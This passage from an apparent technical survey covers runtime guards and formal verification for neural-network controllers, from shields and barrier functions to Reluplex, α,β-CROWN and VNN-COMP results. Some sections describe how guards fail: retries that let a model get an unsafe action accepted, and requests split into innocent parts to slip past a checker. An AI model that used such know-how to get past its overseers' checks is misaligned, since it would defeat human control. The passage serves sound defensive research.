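The guarantee depends on an abstraction, a simplified description of everything the environment might do. If a fault lets in 5 litres a second, the description is wrong and the guarantee no longer holds. The game used by Alshiekh and colleagues counts any event outside the description as a win for the system, because the shield only has to work in environments that match the description. In return, the amount of computation needed to produce a shield depends on the specification and the description, not on the size of the network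 it guards.

### Control barrier functions

Real distances and speeds vary continuously, and a list of states doesn't suit them well. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, survey a method that replaces the list with a function h, which is zero or more at safe states and negative elsewhere. For the car, take h = D − v²/10, the distance to spare after a full stop. Mathematicians have known since the 1940s that a system stays in the safe set if h never decreases while it equals zero. The modern condition applies throughout the set:

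dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from danger, h may fall quickly. The closer h gets to zero, the more slowly it must fall, and at zero it must not fall at all.

With α(h) = h, the condition for the car becomes a limit on its acceleration u:

u ≤ 5(h/v − 1)

At 20 metres per second with 60 metres clear, h is 20 and the limit is 0, so the car may hold its speed but not accelerate. With 52 metres clear, it must slow by at least 2 metres per second every second. With 40 metres clear, it must brake fully. A filter between the model and the brakes picks the permitted acceleration closest to the one the model proposed. This gives a smoother ride than a Simplex switch, which would do nothing until the last moment and then brake hard.

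To find h for a less obvious system, one can start from an emergency manoeuvre. Ames and colleagues define h at each state as the smallest safety margin the system would reach if it began the manoeuvre there and kept to it. With full braking as the manoeuvre and clear distance as the margin, this gives D − v²/10 again. The calculation gets much harder with more variables.

If the condition also holds outside the safe set, it brings a system back in after noise or a modelling error has driven it out. This is useful for many robots but doesn't help the car. With 30 metres left at 20 metres per second, h is −10, and the condition requires harder braking than the brakes can deliver.

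### What the guard has to see

All these methods take D as given. In a real car, a perception system has to work out D from cameras and other sensors, usually with machine learning.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that a drone that must stay inside a block of airspace is easy to guard, because ordinary navigation equipment reports its position and ordinary guidance can bring it back. A self-driving car is harder to guard, because the guard has to know where the other road users are. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But its software kept changing her classification, from vehicle to "other" to bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. Even an error-free stopping-distance check could have let the car drive on if it relied on that software.

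A simple emergency brake with its own conventional sensor does not rely on learned perception, but it deals mainly with obstacles straight ahead. Accidents take many other forms, and one US study sorted accidents into 37 categories. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest changing the task where possible. For example, an automated shuttle bus on its own fenced track would not need sophisticated perception.

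Jackson and colleagues keep the same task but assign perception to a different component. They want a monitor that is simple enough to verify, intervenes only when necessary, and catches real dangers in a wide range of conditions. They argue that a monitor can't have all three qualities if it does its own perception. In snow, for instance, a laser scanner picks up reflections from the flakes. A monitor that ignores scattered reflections may miss a motorcycle, one that responds to them will brake for snow, and one that can tell the difference is too complicated to verify.

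In Certified Control, the main controller does the difficult perception and sends the monitor a certificate with each proposed action. To show that the road is clear, it selects readings from the laser scanner and leaves out those it attributes to snow. The scanner signs each reading cryptographically, so the controller can't invent any. The monitor then checks that

- every selected point is at least the stopping distance away,
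- the points extend across the whole width and height of the lane, and
- the gaps between neighbouring points are below a set maximum.

Each reading shows that the straight line from the scanner to that point is clear, so an obstacle wider and taller than the gaps would have blocked at least one line. If the controller mistakes a fallen branch for snow and omits its reflections, the monitor can detect the gap they leave. In trials with a one-tenth-scale car, the monitor accepted certificates when the controller filtered out confetti representing snow, and rejected them when it wrongly filtered out plastic cables representing branches. The monitor has 32 lines of code and the controller has 2,162. Jackson and colleagues proved the monitor's code correct by hand and used an automated solver to check the argument about gaps for up to 100 points.

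The paper also states what the certificate leaves out. A pole thinner than the gaps can go undetected, and a paper bag is treated the same as a rock of that size. A bug in the controller can produce a bad certificate for a safe action, and the resulting emergency stop may itself be dangerous. The monitor judges each certificate alone, so it can't use a lane marking that was visible a moment ago but is now hidden behind another car. The certificate shows only that the road is clear now, so the monitor still has to assume that it will stay clear while the car brakes.

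*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) approaches the same problem differently, by pairing learned perception with safety-oriented perception and having the two cooperate while the system runs.

### Retries and hidden states

A guard that relies on uncertain measurements will sometimes accept an unsafe action, and retries give a bad model more chances to get one accepted, as an earlier section explained. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, calculate how large this risk can get in control systems. If a guard accepts each unsafe action with probability 5%, and its errors are independent, a model that keeps proposing unsafe actions has a 40% chance of getting at least one accepted in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50.

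Their remedy is to have the gate certify a whole set of actions before it considers any proposal. The relevant error rate is then the probability that the set contains any unsafe action. The set stays fixed within a step, so repeated proposals can't raise this probability. Wan and colleagues prove that this kind of guarantee is both sufficient and necessary to limit unsafe choices by every possible model. It is necessary because a model with access to the true state could pick the unsafe action whenever the set contained one. Over many steps the error rates add up. If the error rate is one in a million per step for 1,000 steps, and there is a one in 10,000 chance that the safety proof for the fallback doesn't apply, the total risk is at most 0.11%, whichever model makes the proposals.

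They also prove a limit on every gate. Suppose the sensors can't distinguish a dry road from an icy one, and holding the speed is safe only on the dry road. A gate that permits holding the speed on ice at most 1% of the time then also permits it on the dry road at most 1% of the time. More computation or a better model doesn't help. Only a sensor that can detect ice would let the gate be both safe and useful.

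### Checking the certificate along the way

For complicated systems, researchers now train a neural network to serve as the barrier function h. They must then prove that the network satisfies the barrier condition at every state, which can take impractically long. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, avoid most of this work by checking the condition only at states the system is about to reach.

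At each step, the monitor computes a region that contains every state the system could reach within a fixed time, given known limits on its controls. If the region contains no unsafe state, the monitor does no further checks. Otherwise, it checks the network's barrier conditions on the part of the boundary h = 0 that lies inside the region. Each check is fairly easy because a ReLU network is linear within small pieces of its input space. A failed check triggers a fail-safe. To trigger it in time, the monitor must look ahead by the time the fail-safe needs plus two observation intervals, and it must finish before the next observation arrives.

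The reduction grows quickly with the number of variables. A grid with 100 points along each axis has 10¹² points in six dimensions, while a path through the same space needs only about 100.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated satellite that approaches another one and receives a command every tenth of a second. A tool that checks the whole space proved two small barrier networks correct in 50 and 253 seconds. It found a fault in a network with 16 layers in 6 seconds, but had produced no result for one with 8 layers after two hours. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when it looked 20 seconds ahead.

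With the 8-layer network, the monitor raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs when it checked 4 seconds ahead, and in 164 when it checked 20 seconds ahead. A warning means that the barrier condition fails somewhere the satellite might go, but the satellite would not necessarily have done anything unsafe. Checking 20 seconds ahead finds more faults in the certificate but interrupts about half the runs. If the satellite is already near the edge of the safe set, the fail-safe may still activate too late. The method also needs a correct description of how the satellite moves, as a full proof would.

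### Proving most of it and shielding the rest

Overseers can also use proof in some regions of the input space and checking in others. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposed proving a network safe on as much of that space as possible before use, and shielding it elsewhere. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, extended this to robots controlled by large pretrained models, which are far too big for existing verification tools.

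The robot's control has two parts. A large model interprets the camera image and the instruction and summarises them in a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network, with two layers of 32 units, takes this list and readings from simple safety sensors, such as distances to nearby obstacles, and picks the action. The proof covers only the small network, but it has to hold for every possible list. In the region the proof covers, the small network won't drive the robot forward into an obstacle, whatever the large model hallucinates. A shield checks the actions everywhere else.

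| Simulated task | Inputs proved safe | Time for the proof | Actions overridden | Success without and with shield | Violations without and with shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat test arena | 99.4% | 23 seconds | 0.09% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| Indoor, custom model | 78.9% | 25 minutes | 0.12% | 73.1%, 71.3% | 1.3%, 0% |
| Indoor, off-the-shelf model | 91.2% | 45 minutes | 1.13% | 80.1%, 68.2% | 2.7%, 0% |
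| Outdoor | 82.7% | 55 minutes | 0.74% | 89.6%, 87.2% | 1.6%, 0% |

The shield prevented every violation, but in the third task it lowered the success rate by 12 percentage points while overriding about one action in ninety. An indoor episode could run to 500 steps, so a low override rate can still mean several overrides per episode, and some of them evidently left the robot unable to finish. That task had a larger proved region than the custom indoor model but nine times as many overrides, so the share of the input space that a proof covers is a poor guide to how often the robot will be outside it.

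"Proved" also needs qualifying, because the verification tool works by sampling. It guarantees, with 99.99% confidence, that at most 0.5% of the certified region is unsafe. A robot that often entered that 0.5% would violate the specification more than 0.5% of the time.

Corsi and colleagues then ran the indoor system on a physical robot for 18 episodes. With the shield, the robot had no collisions, while 27.8% of episodes without the shield ended in one. The robot reached its goal 61.1% of the time either way. With so few episodes, a true collision rate of up to about 15% would still be compatible with seeing none.

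The specifications were rules about single steps, such as not moving forward when an obstacle is close. Such rules are reasonable in the simulated indoor task because the robot advances at most about 6 centimetres per step and needs hardly any room to stop. A car's specification would need to include its stopping distance. Some requirements also depend on things that simple sensors don't detect. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a robot that shouldn't put a glass cup down near the edge of a table.

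### Properties of sets of runs

An invariant extends the check from one output to everything that might follow it. But some requirements can't be expressed as a condition on a single run, however long. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) distinguishes the two kinds of requirement. A *trace* is the record of one run of a system. A *trace property* is a set of acceptable traces, and a system has the property if all its traces are in the set. "The car never hits anything" is a trace property, because we can judge each drive separately. A *hyperproperty* is a set of sets of traces. It applies to all of a system's runs together, so it can require them to relate to each other in a certain way.

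Confidentiality is the main example. Suppose a clinic's scheduling model knows whether a patient's test was positive and must not reveal it. Compare three systems:

- System A offers every patient Tuesday.
- System B offers every patient Thursday.
- System C offers Tuesday after a positive test and Thursday after a negative one.

A and B keep the secret, while C reveals it to anyone who knows its rule. But each run of C is also a possible run of A or B, so any trace property that holds for both A and B also holds for C. Confidentiality is therefore not a trace property, and no checker that sees only the input and the output can enforce it without also blocking A or B.

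A gate that can run the model itself can run it once with the real test result and once with the opposite result, keeping any random seed the same, and release the appointment only if the two runs agree. If they disagree, the gate withholds the appointment whichever result is real, so even the refusal reveals nothing about the test result. This doubles the computation for a yes-or-no secret, and a four-digit PIN would take 10,000 runs. The method also doesn't work for a secret that the model memorised during training, because changing the input doesn't change the weights.

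Computer scientists have extended the logics they use for single runs in order to state such requirements exactly. Finkbeiner's *Temporal Hyperproperties* surveys one of these extensions, HyperLTL, in which a formula can refer to several runs at once, for example all pairs of runs that differ only in a secret.

Checking each output separately can also miss bias in hiring. Suppose a model screens 1,000 applicants, half from each of two equally qualified groups, and invites 100 from one group and 60 from the other. Each rejection may look reasonable, since the model rejected most applicants in both groups. The problem is visible only when the two groups are compared. If applicants from both groups had the same chance of an invitation, a gap this large would occur less than one time in a thousand.

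A gate could rerun each application with only the name changed, as with the clinic. That would catch a model that reacts to names, but not one that reacts to a postcode or school that is more common in one group. The gate could also tally invitations by group, but after ten applicants from each, a difference of two invitations to one could easily be chance. By the time a gap is clear, hundreds of people will have their answers, and the tally doesn't identify which rejections were wrong.

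### What a checker with memory can add

Memory, even a simple tally, helps a checker catch harm that builds up over several outputs, because the checker can treat all past outputs as one long trace. Checking confidentiality requires comparing the actual run with one that never took place, so a record of past outputs isn't enough.

The checker often doesn't need the full record. For insulin, it can keep a running estimate of how much is still active in the body and reject any dose that would take the total above a limit. This single number replaces the history of doses, and "active insulin is below the limit" becomes an invariant like the one for braking. It also relies on a similar assumption about the environment, in this case how quickly insulin wears off in the patient.

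Information is harder to track because it doesn't wear off. Suppose a payroll assistant may reveal averages but not individual salaries. It reports that ten employees earn 50,000 on average, and later that nine of them earn 48,000 on average. Ten salaries add up to 500,000 and nine to 432,000, so the tenth employee earns 68,000. Either answer alone is harmless. A checker that records the first answer can block the second, but it would then block whichever of the two was requested last, even if the person asking was honest.

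The same problem arises when someone takes a request that a system would refuse and splits it into parts that look innocent. A checker with memory can evaluate each new part together with the earlier ones, but it needs a specification that covers combinations of outputs, and 30 outputs have more than a billion subsets. It also can't check outputs that don't pass through it. If someone asks half the questions from a second account, or puts them to another company's model, each checker's record looks harmless.

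## Proving a property of the network over a region of inputs

Network verification, unlike a gate, works on the model's weights. Before anyone uses the model, the overseer tries to prove that no input in a stated region produces a bad output. The problem consists of a network f with fixed weights, a region R of inputs, and a condition the outputs must meet. For the toy insulin model, R might be all readings from 40 to 350, and the condition might be that the dose is at most 5 units.

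A verification tool searches for an input in R whose output violates the condition. Any such input is a counterexample, which can be confirmed by running the network on it once. If the tool shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, also allow a tool to answer "unknown", for example when it runs out of time.

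### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and two ReLU units:

h₁ = max(0, a − b)

h₂ = max(0, b − a)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose we want to prove that y is never more than 1.5. This is true because y is the distance between a and b, which can't exceed 1. A tool has to prove this bound from the network's weights.

Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to attempt the proof. It replaces every number with the range it could lie in. The difference a − b lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and their sum y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the claim. For y to reach 2, a − b would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time, but interval arithmetic doesn't track how h₁ and h₂ are related.

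Splitting the problem into cases solves this. If a ≥ b, then h₂ is 0 and y = a − b, which is at most 1. If a < b, then h₁ is 0 and y = b − a, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1 and the claim holds.

The split works because each ReLU unit either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. Once we fix which of the two each unit does, the whole network is linear and its largest output is easy to find. But n units have 2ⁿ combinations of states, and in some networks all of them can occur. Take n inputs between 0 and 1 and n units of the form max(0, xᵢ − 0.5). Each input can be above or below 0.5 regardless of the others, so every combination is possible. A network with 300 units could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits.

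Practical methods differ in how they avoid going through all these cases.

| Method | Sound? | Complete? | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact solver | Yes, with exact arithmetic | Yes | Up to 2ⁿ cases for n units |
| Interval arithmetic and other abstract interpretation | Yes | No | For intervals, a few runs of the network |
| Linear relaxation | Yes | No | About one gradient computation per bound |
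| Linear relaxation with branch and bound | Yes | Yes, given enough time and suitable splits | From one pass to exponentially many |
| Certified training, then a quick check | Yes | No, but the check succeeds more often | Slower training, then as little as one run per input |

### Exact solvers

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) adapts the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities that is unrelated to the Simplex architecture for controllers. The solver searches for values that satisfy both the network's equations and the negation of the property, such as y > 1.5 when the property is y ≤ 1.5.

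ReLU units are the only nonlinear part of this system. Reluplex gives each unit one variable for its input and another for its output. At first it allows pairs of values that violate the ReLU function, such as an input of 0 and an output of 0.5. It then repairs these violations one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only after repairing it five times. Each split also narrows the possible ranges of other units, which often determines which case applies to them. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the units determined the case for all the rest.

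*Reluplex* compares its solver with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple test cases, with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each, while the best of the others solved three. The paper also proves that the verification problem is NP-complete, so any exact method will probably be too slow for some networks. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) continues this work for convolutional networks, which are common in image processing.

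### Bounds from straight lines

Abstract interpretation, a technique from the analysis of ordinary programs, replaces the exact set of values a program could produce with a simpler shape that contains it, such as the boxes used in interval arithmetic. If the shape contains no bad output, neither does the exact set, so the proof is sound. But a bad output in the shape may be a false alarm, as it was with y, because the shape can include values outside the exact set.

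Linear relaxation uses straight lines instead. When the input z of a ReLU unit lies between −1 and 1, the unit's output is never above the line from 0 at z = −1 to 1 at z = 1, which is (z + 1)/2. For the two units in the example this gives

h₁ ≤ (a − b + 1)/2

h₂ ≤ (b − a + 1)/2

When we add these, a and b cancel and leave y ≤ 1. This proves the claim without any split.

α,β-CROWN, a leading verification tool, applies the same idea to large networks. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain that it works backwards from the output to the inputs, which preserves the connections between units and lets terms cancel. Each unit also needs a line below it, and any slope from 0 to 1 is valid there. The α in the name stands for these slopes, which the tool adjusts to get the best bound. Units whose input can't change sign within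 the region are already linear and need no relaxation.

Linear relaxation fails if we change the example slightly by adding the inputs to the output, so that w = h₁ + h₂ + a + b. This is twice the larger of a and b, so it never exceeds 2. But the relaxation gives only w ≤ 1 + a + b, which can be as large as 3, so it can't prove that w ≤ 2.5.

Branch and bound tightens the bound by splitting the input region into pieces and computing a new bound for each, because the lines fit more closely on smaller regions. If we halve the ranges of a and b, we get four squares with bounds of 1.5, 2, 2 and 2.5, so w ≤ 2.5 holds over the whole region.

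Whether the tool finishes can depend on what it splits. Suppose the claim is w ≤ 2, which is also true. If the tool splits the input region into smaller squares, its bound on the square with a corner at a = b = 1 is always 2 plus the length of the square's side, so it never proves the claim. If it splits on the sign of a − b instead, w is 2a in one case and 2b in the other. Both are at most 2, which proves the claim.

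Splitting units creates its own problem in larger networks. Each split adds a condition, such as a ≥ b, that ordinary bound propagation can't use because it treats units separately. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), β-CROWN solves this by including the conditions in the bounds using extra multipliers, the β in its name.

α,β-CROWN first uses gradients to search for a counterexample, since finding one ends the work. If it finds none, it computes bounds in a single pass, and splits the problem into pieces only if those bounds are inconclusive. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. However, *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes a search tree that grows exponentially, so tools depend heavily on rules of thumb for choosing splits and discarding pieces.

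The function under test can include more than a network. Li and colleagues also use the tool on a controller combined with equations for how a vehicle moves, and on the barrier conditions from the previous section.

### Training a network that is easy to verify

Certified training makes the proof easier by changing the network. One approach computes bounds during training and adds a loss term that penalizes loose bounds. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) does this for networks that help run power grids, using a fast version of CROWN that skips adjusting the slopes.

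Another approach limits how quickly the network's output can change. A function has *Lipschitz constant* L if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains how to build networks with a known constant. The constant of a stack of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants, so stacking layers with constant 1 gives a network with a constant of at most 1.

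Suppose such a network gives each possible answer a score and picks the highest. If the top score leads the next by m, the answer can't change unless the input moves by more than

m / (L√2)

The √2 appears because one score can fall while the other rises. With L = 1, a lead of 0.34 guarantees the answer within a distance of 0.24. The lead alone does not guarantee the answer over any distance. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network's lead of 10.2 on an image fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07.

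Computing this certificate takes one run of the network, so it is practical while a system is in use. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained image classifiers of this kind with one to two billion parameters. Language models are harder because standard attention, the operation that combines information from different words, has no finite Lipschitz constant.

Training for tight bounds has often made networks less accurate on ordinary inputs. Dolcetti and colleagues cite a finding that the loss is drastic, which has discouraged practical use. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, argue that the loss isn't inevitable. If inputs with different right answers are always far enough apart, there is a function that is accurate, stable and easy to certify. They concede that this function may still be hard to learn.

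### When a sound method becomes an unsound program

The proofs behind these methods hold for exact arithmetic, but computers usually round. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated rounding error and reset the calculation when the error grew too large, but they acknowledged that this doesn't guarantee soundness.

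Errors in a certifier can be severe. Brau and colleagues describe a project that formally verified a certifier for Lipschitz networks and found exploitable flaws in an earlier implementation. In one demonstration, the flawed program certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits as stable within a distance of 1.58, although an even larger share had adversarial examples within that distance. Some certifiers also estimate L with a procedure that approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified distance too large. The verifier's code therefore needs its own proof, as a gate's checker does.

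### Rules for aircraft

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers explored replacing a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 neural networks that take up less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs, which describe the speeds and relative positions of the aircraft and an intruder. It scores five possible instructions: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to test ten rules, including these:

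| Rule | Networks tested | Result | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, never advise "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | All proved | 11 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, advise "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, never rank "clear of conflict" last | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
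| If the aircraft are far apart in height and the last advice was "weak left", advise only that or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |
| If the aircraft are far apart in height, never advise a strong turn | 1 | Unknown | – |

These properties concern what the advice should be for every input in a large region. Earlier assurance work tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but this could not rule out a bad answer somewhere between the tested points.

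The developers decided that the counterexamples in the 35 networks showed acceptable behaviour, because the networks have a strong tendency to repeat their previous advice. The rule was stricter than the developers wanted. The counterexample about "weak left", however, confirmed a real discrepancy between the network and the lookup table. Simulations had also shown this discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to fix it.

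Even a network that met all ten rules might not prevent collisions, since collisions also depend on how the aircraft move. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with earlier work that identified the situations in which ACAS X, the wider family of systems, avoids collisions.

Some global properties compare two inputs. One is monotonicity, which made the toy insulin model easy to verify. It requires that for all readings x and x′, if x ≤ x′, then f(x) ≤ f(x′). A tool can test such a property by putting two copies of the network side by side and searching for a pair of inputs that violates it, but this doubles the number of units. Katz and colleagues used two copies to test whether nearby inputs always produce similar scores, and succeeded only on small networks. Monotonicity also follows if the network's output never has a negative slope, and Li and colleagues show how to compute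 bounds on slopes.

### A proof about the neighbourhood of one input

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the model gives a wrong answer. For many image classifiers, the change can be too small for a person to see. A local robustness certificate rules out such changes around one input x:

for all x′ within distance ε of x, f(x′) = f(x).

A local certificate proves that the model's answer is stable across all inputs in a small ball around x. If the model produces the certificate while in use, the overseer can treat it as evidence in a pointwise check for stability and withhold any answer that lacks one. Local certificates therefore combine the two approaches, since the overseer checks one input at a time but each check needs a proof about infinitely many inputs.

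A smaller region around an input takes much less work to verify. For one input to an ACAS Xu network, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that the network's advice was stable within a distance of 0.01, and 4 hours to prove it for a distance of 0.1. For another input, it proved stability within 0.025 but found a counterexample within 0.05.

A classifier that gives more than one answer within a connected region cannot be stable at every input there, because its answer has to change somewhere. A global definition of robustness must therefore either allow the model to abstain near the boundary or limit changes in its scores rather than its answer.

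A stable answer can be wrong, and certifying that it is right would require knowing the right answer. As Brau and colleagues put it, a model that is confidently wrong at x remains confidently wrong throughout the ball. Suppose a model has to label glucose readings "low" if they are below 70, but training has left it with a threshold of 60. It outputs "not low" for every reading from 61 to 69, so a certificate at 65 with ε = 4 is valid, yet all these answers are wrong. If a pump uses the label to decide whether to allow insulin, the answers are also unsafe.

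### Is a fixed distance worth certifying?

Mangal and colleagues defend this kind of certificate mainly as a way to end a contest between attackers and defenders, in which defences tested only against known attacks have repeatedly failed against new ones. A certificate covers every change within ε, including those nobody has thought of yet.

Certificates on test data can also support a statistical claim. Suppose that for inputs drawn from a distribution D, the model is both right and certified 70% of the time. If an attacker moves each input by up to ε, the model is still right at least 70% of the time, as long as the right answers don't change within that distance. To measure the 70%, the overseer needs to know the right answers for the test inputs.

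Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates may give more of an appearance of security than actual security. They point out that an attacker doesn't have to stay within the chosen distance, and may rotate an image or spread a change differently. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, which can be scaled from 0 to 1. Changing each number by 1/255, one brightness step, moves the image by about 1.5 in Euclidean distance. Few people would notice this change, but a certificate with ε = 1 doesn't cover it.

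Mangal and colleagues accept that distance is a poor measure of how similar inputs seem to people, but they doubt that anyone can define that similarity exactly. If a second network judged similarity, an attacker could try to fool both networks at once. They regard stability within a small distance as a minimum requirement, and note that researchers have adapted the same methods to rotations by limiting the angle.

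Mangal and colleagues prove that a certified input is not an adversarial example, while Cullen and colleagues prove that a certificate gives no information about whether someone has attacked the input. Both results can hold because they rest on different assumptions about the attacker. Suppose someone changes a reading of 55, which the model correctly labels "low", to 65. The model now outputs "not low", and the certificate with ε = 4 is valid at 65, so an adversarial example can have a certificate. But if the attacker could move readings by at most 4, the original reading would have been between 61 and 69 and would have received the same label as 65. The result of Mangal and colleagues therefore holds only for attackers who stay within ε, and it doesn't show that the original label was right.

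Certificates can also help an attacker. Cullen and colleagues warn that attackers can use the certified distances to avoid searching where no adversarial examples exist, and advise showing the distances only to trusted users. Mangal and colleagues mention that if a system withholds uncertified answers, an attacker can make it less useful by altering inputs so that certification fails.

One reply to Cullen and colleagues is that partial protection is better than none. They agree in principle, but expect the word "guarantee" to lead people to neglect other safeguards. This worry is reasonable, but they don't support it with evidence about how organisations behave.

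A certificate's usefulness depends largely on where ε comes from. An overseer usually can't limit how much an attacker changes an input, but a measuring instrument may have a known maximum error. If a glucose sensor is accurate to within 15 milligrams per decilitre and the model's label is certified for ε = 15, the model would have given the same label for the patient's true glucose level. The certificate then shows that sensor error didn't change the label, but the overseer still has to find out whether the label is right.

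## How far proofs about networks scale

In 2017, Reluplex took hours to prove properties of networks with 300 ReLU units. Today's tools can prove or disprove some properties of a network with 138 million weights, but none can verify a whole modern language model. Computation, precision and architecture all limit what can be proved, and even a finished proof may not apply to the program that actually runs.

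### Computation

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether some input meets one set of linear conditions while its output meets another, for example whether a glucose reading from 40 to 350 can produce a dose above 5. NP is the class of problems where every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. Here the certificate is a counterexample, which takes one run of the network to check. "Complete" means that we can translate any problem in NP into a question about a ReLU network.

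A verifier that was fast on every network could also quickly decide whether any given logical formula made of clauses such as "p or q or not r" can be true. Most computer scientists believe that no method can do that for every formula. The link is that a network can encode the formula, with one input per letter. When the inputs are 0 for false and 1 for true, the unit max(0, r − p − q) outputs 1 if the clause above is false and 0 if it is true, and the network adds up one such unit per clause. Inputs can also fall between 0 and 1, so the network separately adds up p − max(0, 2p − 1) for every letter, which gives zero only if each input is exactly 0 or 1. Some input makes both sums zero exactly when the formula can be true.

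The theorem concerns the worst case, so we need experiments to learn how common hard networks are and whether training tends to produce them. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the latest annual contest between verification tools. Eleven teams took part, up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems. Each tool ran on a single rented machine, and the time limits for one benchmark usually added up to six hours or less.

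The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results varied a lot between benchmarks:

| Networks | Weights in each | Average time limit | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 2 minutes | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
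| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The original ACAS Xu runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 problems within about two minutes each. Four tools also solved all 100 problems in a benchmark of encoded logical formulas with up to 100 variables. Random formulas of that size are easy for modern solvers, so this result shows only that NP-completeness doesn't make every small case hard.

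The people who propose benchmarks choose the problems, so the shares solved are not estimates for networks in general. The CIFAR-100 set, for example, leaves out images that a basic method can verify. The 18 problems for VGG-16 all concern small changes to particular images, and some allow only a single pixel to change.

VGG-16 is also small by current standards. Kimi K2, a language model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion weights, roughly 7,000 times as many.

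Checking a single output usually takes much less computation than proving that all outputs are safe. To enforce a rule such as "if the intruder is directly ahead, never advise 'clear of conflict'", a gate needs only a few comparisons after each run of the network, however many weights the network has. But Corsi and colleagues note that when a robot can choose from a continuous range of actions under several constraints, finding a safe replacement for an unsafe action may take too long for a fast controller. A proof made before deployment avoids that delay wherever it applies.

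### When a verifier is wrong

Eight of the 13 tools in the contest gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. They gave 1,135 such answers in total, 955 of them from one unfinished tool with a bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. The winner gave one. The count combines false claims of safety with counterexamples that were missing or failed when the organisers ran them, so it overstates how often tools wrongly claimed to have proved safety.

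False proofs are harder to catch than false counterexamples. The organisers check a reported counterexample by running the network on it, but they can refute a reported proof only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than the winner. The benchmark's designers had removed the problems where an attack found a counterexample, so the contest had little chance of exposing a false proof there.

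One remedy is to test verifiers on planted counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find, as the SoundnessBench benchmark does. The winner's one incorrect answer was on this benchmark. Ladner and colleagues also eventually want to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, an overseer who relies on a verifier has to trust the verifier itself, which is a large program.

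### Precision

Bounds from simple shapes can be too loose to prove a true claim. In the previous section, straight-line bounds could only show that the output of a small network computing twice the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1 is at most 3, although its true maximum is 2. Rewriting the network doesn't fully solve this. Maximilian Baader and colleagues proved in 2024 that, for any ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers, relaxations that treat each unit separately fail to give exact bounds on some box of inputs.

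Interval arithmetic has an even more basic limit. Matthew Mirman, Baader and Martin Vechev proved in 2021 that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true specification about those points that intervals can't prove. Both theorems concern a single pass of bounds, so branch and bound can get around them by splitting the problem.

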